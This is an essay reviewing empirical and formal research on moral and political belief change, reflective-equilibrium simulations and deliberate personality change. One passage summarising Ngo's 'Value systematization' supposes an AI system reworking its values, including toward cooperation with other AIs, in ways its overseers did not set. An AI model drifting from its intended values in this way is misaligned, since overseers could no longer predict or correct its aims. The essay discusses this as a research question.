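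The order of the cases did not affect non-philosophers' views of the doctrine. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them didn't connect it with the boxcar. The philosophers apparently did, and chose a principle that fitted the judgements they had just made. The method of reflective equilibrium requires this. But if the judgements depended on the arbitrary order of the cases, a principle adjusted to fit them will extend the influence of that order to cases the person has not yet considered. People who work hard to make their views coherent could therefore be more exposed to path dependence than people who don't.

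The effect on the doctrine did not appear again in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push or Drop first. With 462 philosophers answering, the plausible range for the difference ran from 6 points in the predicted direction to 12 points in the other, which excludes the original gap of 16. Unlike the original, the new experiment had no cases about moral luck and put the disaster problems just before the question about principles. Only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original without already knowing of such research, too few to settle the matter. So order reliably affects judgements of some cases, but its effect on principles is in doubt.

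Which cases the philosophers judged still had some effect on the principles they endorsed. Of the philosophers who had judged Drop, 32% said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had judged Push.

The order in which cases are presented might affect a whole discipline. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Michael Otsuka quoted an earlier conjecture about looping cases, in which the sidetrack bends back towards the five, so the trolley would still reach them if the one person's body did not stop it. Many moral philosophers think it permissible to turn the trolley in these cases. Otsuka suggested that this might be because Judith Jarvis Thomson first presented such a case alongside the ordinary switch case. When he gave undergraduates a looping case after one like Push, most of those who voted thought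 it wrong to kill the one. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers and saw no strong link between the order of the cases and the views defended.

### One counterexample

In the order experiments, everyone saw both cases within minutes. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) tested whether a case shown to only some people can change their belief in a principle for longer. The principle was that in life-or-death situations one should always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives. Most people agree with it, often strongly. The counterexample was Transplant, in which someone could kill one person and use the organs to save five dying patients. Nearly everyone thinks this would be wrong.

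In the first experiment, 195 people online judged six short stories. The last story was Transplant for some and a story with no moral content for the rest. Everyone then rated the principle on a slider without numbers, which was meant to make their answers hard to remember. Sixty-seven came back about six hours later and rated it again among other statements. Among these 67, the people who had read Transplant agreed with the principle less than the others, by 0.79 standard deviations right after the story and by 0.59 when they returned.

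The second experiment began with 373 people and ended with 117. Some of them rated the principle only after the delay, to test whether they would revise it without being prompted. If we picked one person at random from those in this group who had read Transplant and one from those who hadn't, the one who hadn't would agree with the principle more strongly about 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Among people who had also rated the principle earlier in the day, the figure was 80%. Answering at once may therefore help make the change last, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the two groups that had read Transplant.

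About two-thirds of participants dropped out of each experiment, although their early ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who returned. Horne and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may at first have read "whatever means necessary" without thinking of killing. Reading Transplant would then have made them realize what they were agreeing to, which differs slightly from changing their minds.

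The results fit convergence at least as well as path dependence. The story weakened agreement with the principle on average, and the comparison group would probably have shown the same drop if they had read it the next day. Encountering a counterexample later leads to a different endpoint only if something in the meantime has made the person unresponsive to it.

Horne and colleagues suspect that dilemmas change people's minds where outside evidence often fails because dilemmas bring a person's own beliefs into conflict. If so, the paranoid editor, who discounts whatever an adviser says, might still notice a conflict between two of their own convictions.

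### Explaining an answer one never gave

A person who revises themselves many times needs a record of what they used to want, in memory or on paper. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested what happens when that record is wrong. They recruited 140 people for one experiment and 232 for another at Lund University in Sweden. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as returning responsibility for schools from local councils to the state. The software then secretly moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale, and an experimenter went through those two and two unaltered answers with them.

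Participants could correct any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They were more likely to do so if they had been confident in the original answer and, in the second experiment, if they did well on a short test of careful reasoning. All participants had to read out the statement and say where they stood. Half also had to explain why, so those in this half who missed an alteration defended a position they had not taken.

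When participants accepted an altered answer, their own view moved towards it. A few minutes later, the average shift on a 100-point scale was about 20 points if they had only acknowledged the answer and about 30 if they had explained it. After a week, the shifts were about 10 and 20 points, and 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the scale from the original. For unaltered answers, the figures were 12% and 17%.

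These numbers overstate the effect of the alteration alone. The software chose at random which answers to alter, but participants chose which altered answers to accept, and they tended to accept the ones they had been less sure of. Altered answers as a whole, including those that participants corrected, had moved 12 or 13 points more than unaltered ones after a few minutes, and 5 to 7 points more after a week. The benefit of explaining is less certain for the same reason. It appeared when the researchers compared accepted answers with corrected ones, but not reliably across all altered answers, and people who talked for longer about an accepted answer did not shift more. Strandberg's dissertation, *The malleability of political attitudes*, covers several studies of this kind conducted close to real elections, and also gives explanation an important role.

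Strandberg and colleagues do not consider the participants irrational. People partly learn what they think by observing what they say and do, so someone who believes they endorsed a proposal has a reason to think they favour it. Andrade and Ariely's students may have drawn the same kind of inference, but from a choice they had really made.

A self-editor may not be able to rely on memory either. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Wolfe and Williams in which people whose beliefs had changed misremembered their old beliefs as closer to the new ones. Someone partway through a long series of edits might therefore greatly underestimate how much they had changed. They would do better to write down what they valued, and why, before each session, and to keep the notes where nobody could alter them.

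### Talking it over

Most people reflect with others, so the rules of a discussion are also part of the procedure. Strandberg and colleagues describe experiments from the 1960s by Kogan and Wallach in which groups agreed on views more extreme than the average of their members' original views. Psychologists call this group polarisation. Groups that held a discussion changed more than groups that only listened to a recording of one.

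*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which 63 citizens of Colorado met in small groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group's members came from the same city, either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. The discussions reduced disagreement within the groups and increased it between the cities.

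CU Boulder (2016) describes two later experiments by Jessica Keating that built on this one. In both, students with similar politics discussed American presidents and presidential candidates. The first, in 2011, had about 80 students, and the second had about 350, in 66 groups of four to six. The university presents the experiments as further evidence that discussion among like-minded people makes their views more extreme.

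The political scientist James Fishkin uses discussion to opposite effect. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, talks in mixed groups with a moderator, questions experts, and answers the same survey before and after. In 2021 Fishkin and colleagues reported on a poll of more than 500 American voters, held over a long weekend. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive issues. In the most striking example, from Colorado Politics (2026), support among the Republicans for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. The Gazette reports that some of the Democrats' changes were about as large, especially on expensive social programmes.

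The two studies differed in many ways besides group composition, so comparing them does not show that like-minded groups drive people apart and mixed groups bring them together.

| | Colorado groups | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 people from two cities | More than 500 voters from across the country |
| Who sat together | People with similar politics | People with different politics |
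| Information | What members already knew | Balanced briefing and answers from experts |
| Moderator | None | Trained moderators |
| Task | Try to agree on a group answer | No group decision |
| Length | One short session | A long weekend |
| Issues | Warming, affirmative action, civil unions | Five areas, including immigration and health care |
| Date | 2005 | 2019 |
| Comparison group without discussion | None | Yes |

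Any of these could have contributed to the difference. People who have to agree on an answer may suppress their doubts, and a moderator can stop one confident person from dominating. To isolate the effect of group composition, researchers would have to randomly assign people to like-minded or mixed groups and give every group the same briefing, moderator, task and time.

A simple example gives some reason to think that the mix of starting views in a group matters. Suppose six people discuss a proposal, and each knows two arguments for it and one against, all different from the arguments the others know. They give every argument equal weight, so each begins by favouring the proposal by one argument. Once they have shared everything, each has heard twelve arguments for and six against, and favours it by six. Now suppose that three of them instead meet three people who each know one argument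 for the proposal and two against. Everyone leaves with nine arguments on each side and favours neither side. The two groups reach different conclusions even though everyone follows the same rule and nobody reasons badly.

In this example limited information causes the polarisation, so it would disappear if the like-minded group later heard the arguments it had missed and weighed them in the same way. In practice people may have become attached to their position by then. They may also have chosen friends and newspapers that suit it, so the missing arguments might never reach them.

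The deliberative poll has a different limit as evidence of convergence. Many of the Republicans worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes. The evidence they discussed indicated that such immigrants pay sales and Social Security taxes and have low crime rates. Someone could change their mind about deportation after seeing this evidence while caring as much as ever about safety and fairness to taxpayers. The people who write the briefing also somewhat influence where the participants end up, even if they try to be balanced.

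### From a week to a lifetime

Among the experiments that reported effect sizes after the session, Strandberg's had the longest follow-up, at about a week. By then, the average shift in answers that people had accepted and explained had fallen from about 30 points to 20. If it kept shrinking by a third each week, less than one point would remain after eight more weeks. If it levelled off at 15 points, the false answer would have had a permanent effect. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which would happen.

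Other research suggests that people are more stable than most of these experiments imply. In Lund, answers that the experimenters had not altered barely changed in a week. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study by Sears and Funk in which people's party affiliation stayed the same over almost four decades, and other work in which values changed slowly around major life events or not at all. They suggest testing personal values in future experiments, since their own participants judged only specific policies. The boxcar dilemmas come closer to values, but rating one imaginary death against five is still very different from deciding what to devote one's life to.

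This stability may partly depend on the limits of ordinary self-revision. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people's other attitudes, along with their friends, family and usual news sources, may have pulled them back towards their original views. A person who could edit their own motivations might change their other attitudes to match the altered answer the same day, which would leave much less to pull them back.

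## Computer models of reflective equilibrium

Experiments with people end within weeks, long before anyone reaches the end of reflection. A computer can run a simplified form of reflection to its end, then run it again with different starting views or different rules for revising them. These simulations come closer than any laboratory experiment to the ideal test, in which copies of one reasoner differ in a single respect, but the simulated reasoner is only a short program.

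The programs discussed here model reflective equilibrium, a method that Nelson Goodman described in 1955 for justifying rules of logic. We drop a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and we drop an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to give up. Goodman admitted that this was circular but called the circle virtuous, which gave Andreas Freivogel's dissertation, *Virtuously Circular* (2023), its title. John Rawls named the method and made it famous in ethics, where it starts from what he called considered judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version, which does little more than tidy up the initial judgements, from a wide version, which Rawls preferred and which also considers rival principles and the arguments for them. Rawls accepted that the course of reflection might affect which principles a person settled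 on, but set the question aside.

### A model with three aims

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned narrow reflective equilibrium into rules that a computer can follow. In their model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, with fixed facts about which sentences imply which. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. They may have no view on some sentences, and their commitments may conflict indirectly, but they never accept both a sentence and its negation. The person's theory is a consistent set of principles taken from the same list, and its content is everything those principles imply.

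The model scores any combination of commitments and theory on three aims. Account measures how closely the theory's content matches the commitments. Systematicity is high when a few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness measures how much of the initial commitments the person has kept. The overall score is

Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1.

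The person first picks the theory that scores best with their initial commitments. They then pick the commitments that score best with that theory, reconsider the theory, and continue until neither step changes anything. The process always stops, because there are finitely many combinations and every change raises the score.

The person can still stop too early, in a state they could improve only by changing their theory and their commitments at the same time, which the rules don't allow. This seems uncommon in small examples. Beisbart and colleagues ran the model from 500 random starts on a topic with seven sentences, and 95% of runs ended with the highest score available. When they varied the weights instead, 88% of runs did.

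### Two people and four sentences

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. It has four sentences, shortened here:

- Judge: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages.
- Switch: a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.
- Push: a bystander must not push someone in front of the trolley to save five.
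- Rule: a person must let five die if saving them requires killing one.

Rule implies that Judge and Push are true and Switch is false. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

To calculate account, we add 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every sentence it implies that the person has no view on. We divide the total by four (the number of sentences), square the result and subtract it from 1. We calculate faithfulness the same way, adding 1 for every initial commitment the person has dropped or reversed. For systematicity, we subtract one from the number of principles, divide by the number of sentences in the theory's content, square the result and subtract it from 1.

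Marta starts by accepting Judge, Switch and Push. Faithfulness doesn't depend on the theory, so she can ignore it when she chooses one.

| Marta's possible theory | Account | Systematicity | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.894 | 1 | 0.842 |
| Judge, Switch and Push as three principles | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.809 |
| Switch alone | 0.669 | 1 | 0.718 |

She adopts Rule, which is simple and contradicts only one of her commitments. She then reconsiders her commitments and adds Rule to them, because this improves account. If she also keeps Switch, account is 0.9375 and faithfulness stays at 1, for a weighted sum of 0.616. If she rejects Switch, account is 1 and faithfulness falls to 0.9375, for a weighted sum of 0.644. The second sum is higher, so she decides that the bystander must not divert the trolley. Nothing changes after that, which matches Freivogel's result.

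Tomas starts by accepting Switch and has no view on the rest. His best theory is Switch, with a sum of 0.897, compared with 0.776 for Rule. Switch implies that Rule is false, so he adds the negation of Rule to his commitments and stops.

Marta and Tomas had no disagreements at the start, because she held every view he held. They now disagree about both Switch and Rule. If Tomas had also started with Marta's views on Judge and Push, he would have finished where she did.

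The outcome also depends on when Tomas forms those views. Suppose he considers Judge and Push only after reaching his endpoint, agrees with Marta about both, and runs the procedure again. He has now accepted all three judgements that Marta started with, but he has already rejected Rule, the one principle that could have explained Judge and Push together. Over the next few steps, he finds that keeping them as separate principles reduces systematicity too much, so he drops both and returns to his old endpoint, still accepting Switch. The published model does not include judgements added after an endpoint, but if its rules are applied twice in this way, whether Tomas thinks the bystander may divert the trolley depends on the order in which he formed the three judgements.

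Chance can have the same effect. Beisbart and colleagues' example with seven sentences contains two incompatible principles, and in one of the four starts they tried, each principle explains three of the person's five commitments. The program breaks the tie at random, so the same starting state can lead to either of two endpoints. Reversing a single commitment removes the tie. That altered start and the other two all led to the same endpoint, even though one of the three contained a contradiction.

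### The weight on faithfulness

Now suppose Marta cares more about keeping her original views. We leave the weight on systematicity at 0.35, lower account to 0.25 and raise faithfulness to 0.40. She still adopts Rule, but she also keeps Switch, which Rule forbids, so her final views contradict each other. She would lose one sixteenth of the weight on faithfulness by rejecting Switch, and she loses one sixteenth of the weight on account by keeping it. She therefore keeps Switch whenever faithfulness has more weight than account.

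In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024), Freivogel and Cacean tested how general such effects are. They varied the weights and starting points in four versions of the model, with topics of 12 to 18 sentences. Two versions kept the original squared penalties and two used linear ones. Within each pair, one version could replace a whole theory or set of commitments in a single step, while the other could change only one sentence at a time. They mainly concluded that the results depend crucially on the set-up, and no version was best overall.

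The report's *Summary* gives one proven result for the linear versions. If account has more weight than faithfulness, the best-scoring states have a theory that fits the commitments perfectly. If faithfulness has more weight, the person keeps every commitment they began with, so two people who disagree about even one sentence at the start can never reach the same endpoint. Giving account more weight makes full agreement possible but, as Marta and Tomas show in the original version, doesn't guarantee it.

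Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium merely tidies up a person's existing prejudices. In a poster, *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel compared 11,250 runs of the model with simple procedures that only tidy up. The model did better in some settings, generally those with a lot of weight on account and systematicity. For instance, it removed more contradictions.

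### Thousands of starts

To test for convergence, Freivogel generated 13,000 random topics with seven sentences each, and gave each topic two random starts. The analysis covered only the 13,621 of 26,000 runs that reached a full equilibrium, which means the highest possible score and a theory that implies exactly the person's commitments. Of these, 77% had only one possible full equilibrium, and the rest could reach several depending on how the program broke ties.

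Two different starts on the same topic led to the same endpoint much less often. Among the 2,444 pairs in which each start had a single full equilibrium, the two equilibria were the same in 648, or 27%.

By looser standards, reflection did increase agreement. Freivogel called two sets of views compatible if a person could hold both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% to 31%. This overstates how far the two sides moved towards each other. Many of the random starting views contradicted themselves, which made them incompatible with everything, so some of the rise came from people resolving their own contradictions. The average similarity between the two sets of views, a more direct measure, rose from 0.46 to 0.57, where 1 means identical. But 17% of the pairs that started out compatible became incompatible, as Marta and Tomas did.

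Freivogel also ran the model on 30 topics from every possible start, 2,186 per topic. For a typical topic, about 870 starts reached a full equilibrium, but they ended at only 22 different equilibria. The results under other weights help explain what determines the number of different equilibria.

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Pairs with the same endpoint | Typical number of endpoints |
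|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 16 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 22 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 24% | 33 |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 55 |

With faithfulness fixed at 0.10, the number of endpoints doubles as systematicity falls from 0.55 to 0.20. With systematicity fixed at 0.20, raising faithfulness from 0.10 to 0.25 hardly changes the number of endpoints, but fewer pairs reach the same one. The demand for simple theories seems to control how many endpoints there are, while faithfulness seems to keep each person closer to the endpoints near their start. This reading is tentative because it rests on only five settings, the weight on account also changed, and each row leaves out the runs that fell short of a full equilibrium.

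### A community that takes one case at a time

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a different model and gets a much less encouraging result. Ten agents each sort a set of cases into those they accept and those they reject. Each case is a list of yes-or-no features. An agent's rule consists of a model case and a tolerance, the largest share of features on which another case can differ from the model case and still be acceptable.

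Agents consider one case at a time and have intuitions about whether to accept or reject some of them. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can change the model case or the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the decision. Two agents can both follow the method correctly and still choose differently at these points, which Baumgaertner and Lassiter call choice points.

Suppose the cases are lies, and the features are whether a lie is kindly meant, about something small, harmless and told to a stranger. An agent's standard example of an acceptable lie is kindly meant, small, harmless and told to a friend, and the agent accepts any lie that differs from it in at most one respect. The agent then meets an unkind, small, harmless lie told to a stranger, which differs in two respects but feels acceptable. The agent can include it by changing the standard example to an unkind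 lie or to one told to a stranger. Both changes are equally small. But if the next case is an unkind, harmless lie to a friend about something serious, an agent who made the first change will accept it, and an agent who made the second will reject it. The two agents can never agree fully, because verdicts in this model are final and every later change to the rule has to respect them.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model to guarantee that every agent eventually reached an equilibrium. When the ten agents began with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. They reached fewer when they began with the same rule, but they diverged more as the number of cases they had intuitions about grew, because each intuition could create another choice point. Agents who mostly adjusted their tolerance stayed closer together than agents who mostly changed their model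 case.

The community tended to reach few equilibria only when its members shared a starting rule, a way of handling conflicts, a ranking of features by importance, the number of intuitions and the order of cases. Even then, full agreement was not certain. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tied the intuitions to a single key feature, so that agents felt inclined to accept a case only if it had that feature. This helped the agents converge when intuitions were rare, but made no noticeable difference once agents had intuitions about more than roughly a tenth of cases.

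### Why the models disagree

Several modelling choices could explain why Freivogel's agents converge more than Baumgaertner and Lassiter's. Freivogel's agents consider the whole topic at once and can revise anything at every step, so one starting state can lead to different endpoints only through ties. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents take cases in sequence and can't take back a verdict, so an early choice limits every later one. Freivogel's agents also prefer simple theories, which rules out many possible endpoints, whereas Baumgaertner and Lassiter's have no preference among rules that fit the verdicts so far.

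The measures differ too. Baumgaertner and Lassiter counted distinct equilibria, so two agents who disagreed about one case in thirty-two counted the same as two who disagreed about most of them. By that standard, 73% of Freivogel's pairs also failed to converge. The ten agents may also have grown more alike without ever matching exactly.

Nobody has changed these features one at a time within a single model, so we can't say how much each contributes. Real people seem to fall between the two models, since they meet moral questions one by one, as Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents do, but can change their minds about old verdicts. Agents in both models reflect alone. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who shared their rules and verdicts with each other would converge more quickly and reliably.

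### Are several endpoints a defect?

In 2010 the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that reflective equilibrium is too weak to justify the beliefs people end up with. They pointed out that people with different starting points may follow the method perfectly and still disagree, even if each person has only one possible endpoint. One might expect a good method of inquiry to bring careful users together over time. Kelly and McGrath also noted that the method would not exclude someone whose considered judgement is that morality requires killing people at random. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's results make the problem of disagreement look worse, since their agents could diverge even from the same start.

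Freivogel replies that having several endpoints does not mean that anything goes. "Anything goes" could mean that there are as many endpoints as starts, but in the simulations hundreds of starts led to about 22 endpoints. It could also mean that for any sentence, some people will end up accepting it and others rejecting it, which was true of every sentence in all 30 topics. Freivogel answers that people who discover such a disagreement should treat it as a reason to reexamine their own views. This is sensible advice, but the simulations can't be used to test whether it would work, because the agents in the model never meet.

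According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that such people might trace where their reflections diverged and ask whose decision was better at that point. If both decisions still seem reasonable, Scanlon would conclude that the two views are equally justified. In the example of the lies, the agents would find that they diverged over an arbitrary choice between two equally small changes. They might then reopen the question, or each keep a rule that they now know they hold partly by accident.

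Whether having multiple endpoints is a defect depends on what the method is for. If it is meant to find moral facts, at least one of two conflicting endpoints is wrong, and the method doesn't identify which. If it is meant to help people work out what they care about, several endpoints are unsurprising. But a person who could have reached two conflicting endpoints from the same start still can't use the method to determine which one reflects what they care about.

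### Simplicity against conservatism

The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a similar trade-off in *Value systematization*, which is mainly about AI but begins with people. Value systematisation means coming to see one's existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, someone who is upset by various kinds of damage to nature might come to identify as an environmentalist. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a concern for maximising welfare. In each case the person balances simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, or preserving existing values and goals. Utilitarians have to accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant, so Ngo thinks the view appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity.

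Simplicity corresponds roughly to systematicity in the formal model, and conservatism to faithfulness. But faithfulness always measures distance from a person's initial commitments, while conservatism, on a natural reading, measures distance from their current values. A person who judges each change only against their current values could move a long way in small steps, as the curious person did on the way to the monastery.

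Ngo also describes an opposite process, value concretisation, in which values become narrower. Someone who cares about friendship in general may gradually come to care mostly about a few particular friends. The two processes can work together. Once a person has grouped most of their values under one broad value, a leftover value that doesn't fit seems not worth the complexity it adds, and they may drop it. Marta gave up Switch for much the same reason.

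An AI may also be able to systematise the same values in several ways. One that values obedience and human morality might systematise them into doing what people would have wanted in some ideal setting. If it instead combined human morality with a liking for cooperation with other AIs, it might arrive at benevolence towards all agents. Which values it tried to unify first could therefore affect where it ended. Ngo adds that people feel a strong urge to systematise their moral views but little urge to do so with their taste in food, so the same person might have a few possible endpoints in one area and many in another.

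Ngo offers no measurements, and nobody yet knows how much weight real people give to simplicity. The formal models lack these measurements too, although their results depend heavily on the weights. Choosing the weights is also a problem for any procedure that people might want to trust.

### What the models leave out

None of these agents has moods. Rawls's method tries to exclude moods by starting from considered judgements, which McPherson describes in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium* as those a person makes when strong emotion and self-interest have little influence. A person who could rewrite their motivations might not wait for such conditions. We could represent an angry person by adding a few harsh initial commitments, but the agent would then treat these as views worth staying faithful to, even after a real person would have calmed down.

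The agents don't have new experiences either. Beisbart and colleagues fix the sentences and the connections between them in advance, so no agent can discover a new consideration. Tomas's second round of reflection suggests how much new considerations could matter, but two extra sentences are a poor substitute for what a person might learn from a year in a monastery or the birth of a child.

The procedure also stays fixed. If Marta could change her weights and judged the change by her score, she would set the weight on faithfulness to zero, because only her one departure from her original views keeps her score below 1. Her endpoint would then score 1 under her new weights, which would be a case of self-endorsement. Someone else might lock themselves in by raising the weight on faithfulness so far that they never changed a commitment again.

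Finally, the models describe which sentences a person accepts, and accepting a sentence is not the same as caring about something. Marta has concluded that the bystander must not divert the trolley, but she could still hope that he does.

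## People who set out to change their own personality

Psychologists have followed thousands of people who try to become less shy or better organised. Unlike Marta and Tomas, these people have to live with their conclusions. Their efforts are the closest thing to self-editing in ordinary life, although the process is slow and often fails.

Most of the studies use the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and emotional stability (being calm and cheerful rather than anxious, sad or easily upset). People with different personalities could become more alike if they all wanted the same personality, but would grow further apart if each wanted to strengthen the traits they already had.

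### What people want to change

Nearly everyone wants to change when psychologists show them a list of desirable traits. In Nathan Hudson and Brent Roberts's *Goals to change personality traits* (2014), the share of American participants who wanted to change ranged from 87% for agreeableness to 97% for conscientiousness. A list makes it easy to say yes, so for *Who in the World Is Trying to Change Their Personality Traits?* (2021), Baranski, Gardiner and colleagues asked 13,278 college students in 55 countries and Hong Kong to say in their own words whether they were currently trying to change some aspect of their personality, and if so, which. About 60% said they were, from 21% in Kenya to 82% in Thailand.

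The students' aims were similar. Of those who described a goal, 30% were trying to become more emotionally stable, 20% more conscientious, 16% more extraverted and 14% more agreeable. Very few wanted to become more open, honest or humble, or to have less of any desirable trait. The rare exceptions included students who thought they were naive and wanted to trust people less.

Students also tended to work on traits they were low in. The less extraverted they were, the more likely they were to be trying to become more extraverted (a correlation of −0.23), and the link was a little weaker for productiveness (−0.16). One exception was agreeableness in the United States, which was unrelated to whether students were trying to become more agreeable, although the two were related in more than a dozen other countries.

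In *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, Gander and Wagner (2023) surveyed 2,792 German-speaking and 6,787 English-speaking adults about 24 narrower traits, such as kindness, bravery and perseverance. On average, both groups wanted more of all 24 traits, especially the ones they lacked. The result was similar when partners, friends and relatives rated the German speakers' traits, so it doesn't depend only on how people see themselves.

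We would expect this if people shared a target, as under rule B in the toy model, but some traits do not fit the pattern.

| Trait | Who most wants more of it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | People who have less | Baranski and colleagues |
| Most of the 24 narrower traits | People who have less | Gander and Wagner |
| Honesty and humility, measured as one trait | No clear difference | Earlier work cited by Gander and Wagner |
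| Machiavellianism (readiness to manipulate people) | People who have more | Earlier work cited by Gander and Wagner |
| Spirituality | People who have more | Gander and Wagner |

Spiritual people wanted to become more spiritual, while people with little spirituality rarely wanted more of it. If both groups could change their own personalities, they might become equally well organised and still move further apart on religion.

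Even when people aim for what they lack, they don't necessarily become more alike. In Gander and Wagner's first study, the average correlation between having a trait and wanting more of it was −0.26. With a correlation of that size, if everyone got the change they wanted, the spread in trait levels would shrink only if the changes varied less than about half as much as the original levels. If the changes varied as much as the levels did, the spread would grow by about 22%. Low scorers would still gain on high scorers on average, but some low scorers would hardly change and some high scorers would rise a lot. The survey asked whether people wanted "more" or "much more" of a trait, so we can't tell from it how large the changes would be.

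### Why people want the same things

Social approval may explain the shared target, since teachers, employers and friends all reward people for being calm, diligent and sociable. If so, communities that admired different traits would produce different endpoints. Gander and Wagner tested part of this idea and found that traits people in a region thought their country valued were not reliably more popular as goals once they accounted for other explanations. However, people admire all 24 traits, so the study can't show whether approval explains why they wanted more of them rather than less. *Volitional Personality Development*, a review of the field by Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues (2026), lists pressure to conform among the ethical risks of programmes that help people change.

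Apart from a person's current level of a trait, the best predictor of wanting more of it was how much they thought it contributed to well-being. This suggests that people want many of these traits largely as means to something else. Two people with different values could both decide to become better organised without their values becoming more similar.

### Whether they succeed

Hudson and Fraley's *Volitional personality trait change* (2015) describes two 16-week experiments. In both, people who wanted more of a trait at the start tended to report that they had gained some. The researchers also randomly assigned some participants to set themselves weekly goals, which made no difference in the first experiment. In the second, they coached these participants to make specific plans, such as phoning a particular friend to suggest lunch, and to decide in advance how they would act in a given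 situation. The coached group gained more in extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability than the control group. The changes in both experiments were self-reported, and the British Psychological Society described them as very modest.

Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2018), in *You Have to Follow Through*, tested whether doing the exercises matters. Over 15 weeks, 377 psychology students chose which traits to work on and accepted up to four challenges a week, such as introducing themselves to someone new. Students who completed more challenges gained more in extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. Completing two extraversion challenges a week predicted a rise of 0.17 standard deviations over the semester, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.31. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.

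Choosing a trait to work on did not help by itself. Among students who completed the same number of challenges, those who had accepted more tended to do worse on every trait except openness. Completing openness challenges was associated with a slight fall in openness. Since students decided how many challenges to complete, we can't be sure that the challenges caused the gains, because those who completed more may have been changing already.

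*Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger trial, in which a smartphone program coached people for three months towards a goal they had chosen. The researchers randomly assigned some of the 1,523 participants to a waiting list. The coached group changed more than the waiting group, in the directions they wanted. People who knew the participants also noticed changes, though smaller ones, and the changes were still there three months after the coaching ended.

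Similar changes also occur outside self-improvement programmes. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017) combined 207 studies, mostly of clinical treatments, and found an average change of about 0.37 standard deviations over 24 weeks. Brent Roberts, who worked on the review, discusses the objection that treatment may have relieved a temporary state such as depression without changing the underlying trait. The studies rarely tracked both, and none of the team's indirect tests was definitive.

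Newer studies by Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues (2025), reported in *What explains personality change intervention effects?*, give more reason for doubt. They recruited 2,094 people across three studies and compared two online programmes, one to help people improve themselves and the other to help them accept themselves as they were. After three months, both groups described their personalities as closer to their ideal. But the second study added a waiting list, and people on it changed about as much. The third study suggested that advertising a programme for personality change attracts people who are likely to report improvement and leads them to expect it.

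In these studies, participants' descriptions of themselves moved towards their ideal, while the ideal stayed the same on average. People who simply wanted more of a trait would have raised their ideal as they approached it, so the result fits a fixed target better than an open-ended desire for more. The evidence is limited because the studies lasted six months at most, and a stable average could hide individual ideals that moved in opposite directions. If only participants' self-ratings changed, we would also know little about what they would want after a real change.

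Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, gave 165 people aged 19 to 78 an eight-week course in handling stress and other people, then followed them for a year. They used questionnaires and a timed sorting task, on which answers are harder to slant. Self-ratings of emotional stability and extraversion both changed, but the sorting task showed a change only in extraversion. Younger and older adults changed by similar amounts. This analysis did not compare participants with people on a waiting list, so it can't show how much the course contributed.

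### What people would rather keep

A person may want to be calmer but refuse to change a trait they see as part of who they are. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to enhance various traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to the self, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. Their moral views predicted whether they wanted a drug to be legal, but not whether they were willing to take it.

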